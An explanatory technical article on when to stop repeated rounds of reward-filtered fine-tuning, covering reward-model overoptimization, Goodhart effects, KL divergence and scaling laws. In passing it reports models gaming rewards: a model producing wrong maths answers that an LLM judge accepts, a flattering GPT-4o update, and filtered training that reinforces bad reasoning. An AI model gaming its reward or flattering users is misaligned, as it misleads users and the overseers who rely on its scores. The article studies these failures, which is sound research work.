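# Early stopping of repeated reward-filtered fine-tuning on a held-out reward signal, and overoptimization of that signal

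## What is being stopped, and what is it measured against?

Reward-filtered fine-tuning uses a language model's own answers to improve it. The model answers each of many questions several times, and a program scores the answers. The developer discards most of them, trains the model on the rest, and has the improved model answer again. One full cycle is called a filter-then-fine-tune round. Researchers also call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, expert iteration or reinforced self-training.

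The score is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. In the first rounds, the answers usually improve as their scores rise. Later, the scores often keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Developers therefore keep some measure out of the training and check it as training proceeds. When that measure starts to fall, they stop or return to an earlier saved copy of the model (a checkpoint). This practice is called early stopping, and it long predates language models.

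### The loop

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers everyday questions, such as why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator or how to read a payslip. The developer has a model that already answers passably, a few thousand practice questions (the prompts) and a reward model. A reward model is a second network that learns from human comparisons between pairs of answers to give any new answer a numerical score.

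In each round, the model writes N answers to every question, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The reward model scores them, and the developer keeps those with high scores. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the kept answers, which makes similar answers more probable. Fine-tuning is ordinary training on a small, chosen set of examples. The fine-tuned model writes the answers for the next round.

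The filter leaves more room for choice than it seems to. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, works through a case with five prompts and four answers to each:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Question 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Question 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
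| Question 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Question 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best answer to each question gives one training example per question, including question 5, where the best answer scores a mediocre 0.6. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives two examples for question 3 and none for question 5. Filters that only check for a right answer also favour easy problems, because those yield more right answers. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and kept at most ten of them for this reason.

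Developers also differ over which model to fine-tune in each round. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, kept training the current model, whereas Singh and colleagues returned to the original model every round and trained it on the newest answers. In both designs the latest model generates the training data, so any change in its behavior from one round can carry over to the next.

The loop is in current use. *AuXSpec* (2026) ran three rounds to teach a model to write formal specifications of programs, and 1,444 of 3,208 attempts passed the filter in the last round. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) ran three rounds on 73 counting problems, with 64 samples per problem per round, and reached 70.1% accuracy on test problems. A single round with the same total number of samples reached 66.9%. The extra 3.2 points came from sampling the improved model instead of the original, though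 this is one small synthetic task.

### The proxy, the signal and the real thing

The training proxy is the reward that filters the answers. The gold reward is what the developer wants, which is for people with a question to get a correct and useful answer. The stopping signal is a separate measure that the developer watches to decide when to halt training or which checkpoint to keep. It doesn't filter samples or supply gradients (the corrections that training makes to a model's internal numbers).

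If we could measure the gold reward at every checkpoint, we would not need a separate stopping signal, but measuring it that often is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that accurate estimates of human preference take many labels, especially when the differences are small, as they are between neighbouring checkpoints. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near one half is about ±10 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons, or 36,000 if repeated after each of fifteen rounds.

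Evaluations usually rely on more reward-model scores than human judgments. Dong and colleagues, for example, scored their models with the reward model on 4,608 test prompts but had people judge only 100. In one of the human comparisons, their model beat another 44 to 32 with 24 ties, a lead that chance could easily produce.

Researchers avoid the expense of human judging by simulating it. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models. It can also score as many checkpoints as the researchers like. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and retrained the proxy on fresh comparisons in every round, whereas the plain loop keeps the same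 proxy while the model changes. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judges, and its judgments do not always match those of real people.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

Two faults can make the training score a poor measure of quality. In overfitting, the model learns the practice questions instead of how to answer questions in general. It gives a polished reply to a practice question about bread but does no better than before on a new question about rice. The reward model's scores rise on the practice questions and stall or fall on new ones. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting when their training scores kept rising and their test scores did not.

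Overoptimization is the stretch of training in which the proxy score still rises while the gold reward falls. The model gets better at earning the score, on new questions as much as on old ones, but the score is wrong. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers, the model learns to give them everywhere. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert notes that scores improve even on the validation set, so the problem is the metric rather than generalization.

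More practice questions help against overfitting but don't correct a bias in the reward model, which will also affect the scores of the new answers. The two faults can also be linked, because the reward model is itself a trained network and may have overfitted the comparisons it was trained on, which Lambert lists among the sources of error. The reward model's overfitting then appears as overoptimization in the network being fine-tuned.

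### What "held out" refers to

People use "held-out reward" for at least three arrangements, which keep different things away from training.

The easiest held-out signal to obtain comes from setting aside some questions and scoring the answers to them with the reward model used in training. Dong and colleagues do this with 4,608 test prompts. Because only the questions are new, this signal can reveal overfitting to the training questions, but a bias in the reward model will raise the held-out score just as it raises the training score.

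A separate reward model trained on different human comparisons gives a more independent held-out signal. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other only scored the results. The second model need not repeat errors that the first picked up by chance from its own half, but it will repeat whatever the two halves have in common. If the people who made the comparisons overvalued length, for example, both halves will reflect that.

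The developer can also score checkpoints without a reward model, either with a task evaluation, such as 500 questions with known answers, or by showing people pairs of answers from two checkpoints. This is the most independent of these arrangements because the scoring method itself is held out, but it still covers only what somebody thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it within days. By Lambert's account, the offline evaluations had looked good and users in trial comparisons had preferred the new version. He also reports that expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation tracked flattery. OpenAI had trained that model by reinforcement learning, not filtering, but the evaluations would have had the same gap with either method.

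Which arrangement a stopping signal belongs to depends on what it shares with the training proxy, not on its label. In Chaudhry's experiment, the same program filtered the training samples and marked the test, in both cases by comparing each final answer with the known number. Test accuracy was therefore the training reward measured on new problems. If a learned reward model had done the filtering, the same accuracy measure would have been an independent task evaluation.

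### Three decisions under one name

The developer makes three decisions about stopping. The first is how long to fine-tune on the kept answers within a round, since the model learns little from them if training is too short and memorizes them if it is too long. The second is how many rounds of sampling and filtering to run. The third is which saved checkpoint to use at the end.

The algorithm of Singh and colleagues treats the first two separately. Its inner loop trains for as long as the reward on a validation set improves, while the number of rounds is a separate setting. Dong and colleagues let the number of rounds depend on the reward. They considered a run finished when the reward stayed around the same level for three consecutive rounds, which took 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers per question and 15 to 18 with eight. Such a rule finds the point where the score stops improving,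 which may be well past the best model if the score is flawed.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) distinguish stopping a run from choosing a checkpoint, which they define as deciding what to keep from a completed run. Across 75 ordinary fine-tuning runs without a reward filter, the accuracy of a run's best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points. The choice can therefore matter, but finding the best checkpoint requires validation data, which also cost money.

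Halting also affects every later round, because the model produced by one round writes the training data for the next. Choosing a checkpoint after the last round leaves the run unchanged. This uses computing time on rounds that the developer then discards, but it lets the developer see whether a dip was temporary or the start of a decline.

In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents to work on a continuous stream of input, the choice of checkpoint depends on the measure. After one round of filtered fine-tuning, the final checkpoint succeeded on 72.0% of streaming tasks and 63.5% of turn-by-turn tasks. The "balanced" checkpoint from the same round scored 68.5% and 71.0%. A developer who looked only at the streaming score would have kept the final checkpoint, but one who looked at both scores might well have kept the balanced one. The ranking is uncertain, because with 200 test scenarios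 the margins of error overlap.

### How far the model has moved

Rounds are a poor unit of progress because a round that picks the best of 64 answers pushes the model harder than one that picks the best of four. Researchers therefore often use KL divergence to measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over answers written by the new model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

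For one procedure there is a ready formula. Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, with no training at all. It is also what a round of the loop aims at: Dong and colleagues describe their model as learning, round after round, from its own best-of-n answers. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the model that supplies the answers is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

An answer's rank u is its position by score among all the answers the model might give, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to land near u. The logarithm of that factor, averaged over best-of-n draws, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

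For n = 4, an answer at the very top becomes four times as probable, and one in the middle becomes half as probable. The KL divergence is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, so a typical winner is about 1.9 times as probable under best-of-4 as under the original model.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound by another route. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long free-form replies, but it is a poor approximation when there are few possible answers. If the model can only say yes or no, each with probability one half, best-of-4 moves it by 0.46 nats, and no value of n can move it more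 than 0.69 nats.

If fine-tuning copied best-of-4 perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, the second round would pick the best of four answers that were each already the best of four, which is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. The third round would be equivalent to best-of-64. The formula gives distances from the original model of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats after one, two and three rounds, so the second and third distances are more than two and three times the first. Real fine-tuning copies imperfectly, so a developer has to measure the distance instead of calculating it from the formula.

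Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, since a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect any reward. Within one method, however, reward follows an orderly curve when plotted against d, the square root of KL divergence. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Best-of-4 has d = 0.80.

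## How does true quality rise and then fall as a reward model is optimized?

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true quality closely enough to fit a formula to it. Their experiment covers one stretch of optimization against a fixed reward model, which is simpler than repeated rounds. Later researchers have mostly reused their design.

### The 2022 experiment

The starting model had 1.2 billion parameters and had learned from human-written examples to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the starting model's answers, without random error. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest to check the proxy models.

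They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in many small steps so that answers with high proxy scores become more probable. The gold model scored the results on a scale where the starting model averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation. As n grew, or as reinforcement learning went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

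The pattern shows only in averages over many questions. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "a sponge" highest among ten answers. Its top choice among 100 was a passage about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored that passage at −0.34. The proxy's top choice among 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge's 0.48, though most people would prefer the sponge.

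### The two curves

For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward at distance d from the starting model closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, the formula that fits is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α describes how fast the gold reward rises and β describes how strongly the curve bends downward. The researchers estimate both from data, separately for each method and reward model.

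True quality peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying various shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than deriving them from a theory. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because they chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then fitted new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope either predicted later results worse or needed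 an extra coefficient.

Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further for the same gain. Each step starts from the model the last step produced, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

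### A toy curve

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of d − d²/4. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats.

| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
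| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Any n between about 29 and 1,080 gives a gain within 5% of the best, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. The flatness also makes the peak hard to find. The gains at n = 64 and n = 147 differ by about 0.012 standard deviations, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 50,000 independently scored answers at each n.

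Gold reward alone doesn't show which side of the peak a model is on, either. The gain is 0.75 both at d = 1, where the model has moved 1 nat, and at d = 3, where it has moved 9.

With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = 20, or about 400 nats, with a gain of 5. Coefficients fitted to one method therefore can't be used to predict the other. The reinforcement-learning peak is also far more sensitive to the coefficients. If β is 10% higher, the best-of-n peak moves from 2.0 to 1.8, but the reinforcement-learning peak moves from 20 to 14. A developer would need very precise early measurements to predict the reinforcement-learning peak.

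### Noise lowers the gain

Noise in the reward model is the obvious possible cause of the gold reward starting to fall after rising. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus random error unrelated to quality. The highest scores then come partly from quality and partly from luck, so the true quality of those answers is lower than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues discuss this as regressional Goodhart, named after regression to the mean and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

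If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores s points above average on the proxy is better than average by

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of an answer's proxy advantage is real on average. An answer that scores 2 points above average is 1.5 points better, and one that scores 4 points above is 3 points better. This share stays the same at higher scores, so noise makes the gold reward rise less steeply but never makes it fall. The same is approximately true if the noise stays within narrow bounds. Gao and colleagues see the effect of noise in α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

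Whether quality eventually falls depends on the assumptions, especially the one about extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that quality still rises without limit if the independent error is light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. If the error is heavy-tailed, nearly all the extreme scores come from extreme errors, and the average quality of the selected answers falls back to its starting level. In that case, noise alone makes quality rise and then fall, though not below that level. They also prove that, with heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no gain in quality, even if its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily small.

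Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such heavy tails. They scored 16,000 sequences from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that would let a model exploit the reward so easily. They conclude that true quality probably fell in the 2022 experiment because the reward model's error was not independent of quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

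However, dependence between quality and error isn't enough on its own to make quality rise and then fall. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) assume that quality and error are correlated and jointly normal, and that quality varies more than error. Quality still rises without limit. When the two are jointly normal, expected quality is a linear function of the proxy score, so it can rise or fall as the score increases, but it can't rise and then fall.

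In their other example, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest on the worst answers, and optimization drives quality to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier distinguished such harmful cases from those where further optimization is merely useless. Quality can rise and then fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as scores get higher.

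### Errors among the best-scoring answers cause the fall

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that the starting model usually writes. Suppose that in those comparisons the longer explanation of why bread goes stale was nearly always better, because the short ones left out the reason. The reward model learns that longer is better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the reward model keeps giving higher scores for extra length that no longer helps. This is called extremal Goodhart, where the relation between score and quality holds in the usual range but breaks down outside it. Gao and colleagues, who also use length as an example, expect this effect to be mainly responsible for β and therefore for the fall, but this is their interpretation of the curves and they didn't test it separately.

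Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) support this mathematically in *Chasing the Tail*. They compare hypothetical reward models that each misrank a different part of the quality range. Optimization shifts probability towards high-scoring answers exponentially, so soon only mistakes about excellent answers matter much. A reward model that reverses the order of the best answers looks acceptable while the KL divergence is small, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. One that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly soon comes close to the best achievable result.

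Suppose a faulty reward model used for best-of-n ranks the worse half of all answers correctly and places the better half above them, but in reverse order, so that its top-ranked answer is of middling quality. A single random answer is on average at the 50th percentile of quality. The answer the reward model picks from four is on average at the 66th percentile, from 16 at the 56th, and from 64 at the 52nd. This reward model is still right about 75% of random pairs, the top of the 60% to 75% range that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports for its reward models. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under heavy optimization.

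A much smaller fault in the proxy can still produce a peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward only among the highest scores. The true reward again rose and then fell. They describe four possible shapes for the true reward curve: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. If the proxy conflicts with the true reward throughout, it is best not to optimize at all.

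Khalaf and colleagues also state an overly broad theorem, that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any true reward function. As a counterexample, suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are good, that those above the 99.9th are good too, and that all others are bad. The chance of picking a good answer is 40% with one draw, 61% with the best of three, 10% with the best of 100, and nearly 100% with the best of 10,000. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A developer can't usually check this, so a fall in quality doesn't prove that the best model has already been reached.

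### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies have a smaller β. In the 2022 experiment, the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, though for reinforcement learning the same α fit all sizes. Halving β in the toy curve doubles both the peak distance and the peak gain, to d = 4 and a gain of 2. Best-of-n would need about 24 million answers per question to reach that distance, so with a good enough reward model, a developer who only samples will run out of computing power long before reaching the peak.

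The size of the model being optimized made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Coste and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they repeated the experiment with other, openly available models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and up to 12,500 answers per question. They also ran it with a quarter of the comparison labels deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among human judges.

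Gao and colleagues found no clean law linking the amount of data to α and β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely changed the error on held-out comparisons, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones clearly reduced it.

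Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The formula combines two ceilings, both derived for normally distributed rewards. A model that stays within K nats of its start can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good its information. The second ceiling comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of those are relevant to any new question. Even a model that used the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of that many random draws lies around √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Moving the model further doesn't raise this second ceiling, because it adds no information to the comparisons.

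Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL divergence of about log(pM). Nobody knows p in practice, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for setting one. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the recommended divergence by 2.3 nats. If the toy curve's peak moved by the same amount and α stayed the same, the peak would move from 4 to 6.3 nats and the gain there would rise from 1 to 1.25. That is a small improvement for ten times the labelling, and each further tenfold increase would add less.

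They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The peaks followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula. The law also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

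The 2026 law accounts for the climb in gold reward and the height of the peak, but not for the fall afterwards, which the β from 2022 still describes. The theory behind the new law assumes that the proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy gives only average scores to answers it has no evidence about, so proxy and gold gains agree on average, and optimizing too hard wastes effort but does no harm. Real reward models give confident scores to unfamiliar answers, so optimizing against them can lower the gold reward.

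It also leaves the recommended KL divergence less well tested than the gain, because the researchers fitted the height of the peaks but not their location. Their largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 nats. As in the best-of-n half of the 2022 experiment, they used no human judges and did not fine-tune the model that writes the answers.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and is meant to keep the model where the reward model is still reliable. Plain filtering has no such penalty, so the developer limits how far the model moves by choosing how many answers to sample and when to stop training.

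Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. They ran reinforcement learning with several penalty weights, and in every run the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. A heavier penalty made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

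Using openly available models, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty alone removed overoptimization only when its weight was so large that the final model was clearly worse. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used learned reward models to train models to follow instructions, and stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. With a penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 44.2% without one, and the two smaller models also did better with a penalty. This suggests that a penalty is not just another form of early stopping, though part of the difference may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best penalty weight and the runs without a penalty had no such setting to adjust.

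Whether the penalty helps also depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When a fixed rule checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it, because the unpenalized model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

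In a separate summarization experiment with a gold reward model, they kept the penalty but regularly reset its reference point, initially the original model, to the current model. At the same distance from the original model, this gave a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty weight they tried. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. In that setting, at least, a model's quality depended on how it was optimized as well as on how far it had moved from the original model.

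## Why do repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning stop helping?

Each round filters answers from a model already trained on the answers that earlier rounds selected. If the reward model stays the same, a few rounds of mild filtering add up to one very strict filter, and the gold reward can peak and then fall, as it does in a single long run. Further rounds can also stop helping even when the reward is sound, because the model may have learned all it can from the training questions or may lose abilities as it trains on its own answers.

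### How selection compounds

Suppose the reward model never changes, no two answers tie, and fine-tuning copies the winning answers perfectly. As before, rank the starting model's answers from 0 to 1 by score. A single answer ranks below u with probability u. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. So after one round, the model gives an answer ranked below u with probability uⁿ.

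In the second round, n answers from this new model must all rank below u, which has probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After T rounds the exponent is n^T. That is exactly the distribution of one best-of-N selection from the starting model, with N = n^T. Putting this N into the KL formula for best-of-n gives a distance from the starting model of

T log n − 1 + n^(−T).

After the first two rounds, each further round of best-of-4 adds close to log 4, or 1.39 nats. On the toy curve, six rounds look like this:

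| Round | Equivalent single selection | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 6 | best of 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 3.6 | 0.88 |

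The proxy column gives the average rise in score, measured in standard deviations, assuming that the starting model's scores are normally distributed. It increases in every round, and the last round still adds 0.4. The gold reward gains 0.26 in round two, 0.09 in round three and 0.01 in round four, and then starts to fall. Most of the benefit comes early, and the gold reward is almost flat for two rounds before it drops noticeably.

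The distance depends on T log n, so the number of rounds (T) means little without the number of answers per question (n). With 64 answers per question instead of four, the same toy curve gives gains of 0.99 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.52 after three. A developer who copies a three-round limit from another run but samples more answers per question may stop far past the peak.

Repetition also allows severe selection with far fewer answers. Six rounds of best-of-4 need 24 answers per question, whereas a single best-of-4,096 needs 4,096. With β halved, a single selection would need about 24 million answers per question to reach the toy curve's peak, but twelve rounds of best-of-4 get almost that far with 48. A good reward model therefore offers less protection in the loop than in plain sampling, where developers usually stop before the peak because reaching it would take too many answers.

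### Real fine-tuning is an imperfect copy

In practice, each round fine-tunes the model on a limited number of kept answers, often one per question. The model has to generalize from these to everything else, so it may change less than the formula predicts. It may also change more, because training several times on the same answer can make that answer more probable than it was among the winners. Some of the change will be unrelated to the reward.

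The curve is also uncertain, because Gao and colleagues did not fit either of their formulas to repeated filtering and fine-tuning. A model trained that way could follow either curve or neither. The table is best read as a guide to how quality can rise and then fall, not as a forecast of the round in which it will peak.

The assumption about ties matters most when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. Suppose the model answers a question correctly one time in four and the developer keeps every correct answer. A model that learned to match the kept answers perfectly would always be correct, and it would give the various correct answers in the same proportions as before. Filtering again would remove nothing, so the model would move log 4, or 1.39 nats, in the first round and then stop.

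A learned reward has no such stopping point. In 2023 Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which filters by a real-valued reward. As Singh and colleagues describe it, ReST fine-tunes several times on each batch of samples and raises the score threshold each time. If the threshold first keeps the top half of the answers, then the top quarter, then the top eighth, a model that perfectly copies the kept answers moves another 0.69 nats away from the model that generated them at each step. With a right-or-wrong reward, raising the threshold has no effect, because every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same answers.

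Later rounds with a right-or-wrong filter can therefore help only because the earlier copies were imperfect. A fine-tuned model still makes mistakes that another round can reduce. It may also solve questions that the starting model failed every time, which adds training examples the first round lacked. Both sources of improvement shrink as the model gets better.

### Rounds that check answers

In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested a loop of this kind, called ReST-EM, on PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. They checked answers to competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset) against known solutions and ran tests on answers to introductory programming problems (APPS). Scores on the training problems rose by about the same amount in every round.

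Scores on new problems did not keep up. On mathematics, the larger model made most of its improvement in the first round. It reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On programming, the second round lowered the model's scores on both new APPS problems and HumanEval, a separate programming test.

The theory behind the method predicts the steady rise on the training problems. Singh and colleagues derive their loop from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model to them. If each refit is exact, a lower bound on the model's log-probability of earning the reward never falls from one round to the next, but this guarantee covers only the training reward on the training problems.

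The researchers suspect that the model overfitted, since the training sets are small. APPS has 2,342 training problems and MATH has 7,500. They also used tests to mark the new programming problems, so a model that had learned to exploit a general weakness in the tests would probably have scored higher on those too. Its score fell instead, which suggests that it had learned things that were useful only on the training problems.

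Singh and colleagues found that extra rounds improved mathematics results more than extra samples did. When they ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, the model reached 40.3%, below the results for both two and three rounds.

However, the margins on mathematics are small. In a separate experiment, the model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than the one trained on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues said may have been due to variation between training runs. They did not have the resources to repeat the runs and measure that variation. It could also explain a difference of one or two points between rounds.

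The supply of correct answers was also limited. The model produced at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 mathematics questions, so the rest added no training data. The fine-tuned model still beat the original when both had many attempts at each problem, but its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. Much of the training seems to have made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally.

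### Recent results on both sides

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, compared several such loops on newer models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). STaR, a method from 2022, takes one answer per question, whereas ReST-EM here takes ten. HSIR, their own method, adds ways of finding more correct answers to hard questions and removing repetitive reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models and two tasks:

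| Method | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

A single round with as many samples as three rounds of ReST-EM averaged 67.4% across the tasks, so repetition again helped more than extra sampling. Results differed by task, though. ReST-EM improved the 7-billion-parameter model's medical accuracy by less than three points over three rounds, and STaR slightly lowered it.

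Zhong and colleagues then extended the medical experiment to five rounds with the smallest model. Under both STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then declined. Retraining the original model in every round and mixing in 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model did not prevent the decline. The result comes from one small model on one task, and with 1,273 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about ±2.7 points.

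One suggested explanation is that the models overfitted easy questions, which supply most of the correct answers. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts at more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 training questions. HSIR takes failed answers in which an intermediate step had already reached the right result, cuts the reasoning off there, and has the model write its final answer. With HSIR, accuracy improved in all five rounds, though by less each time.

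This supports the explanation, but HSIR changes two things at once. After one round on the medical questions, the smallest model scored 41.6% with ReST-EM, 44.5% when it also recovered failed answers, 42.7% when it removed repetitive ones, and 45.3% with both changes. Recovering answers to hard questions therefore raised the score more than removing repetitive answers did, at least in the first round.

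The multiple-choice format may also have contributed. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and the filter will keep those correct guesses along with whatever reasoning came before them. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In such cases the answer check is a flawed proxy, and further rounds can strengthen the bad reasoning.

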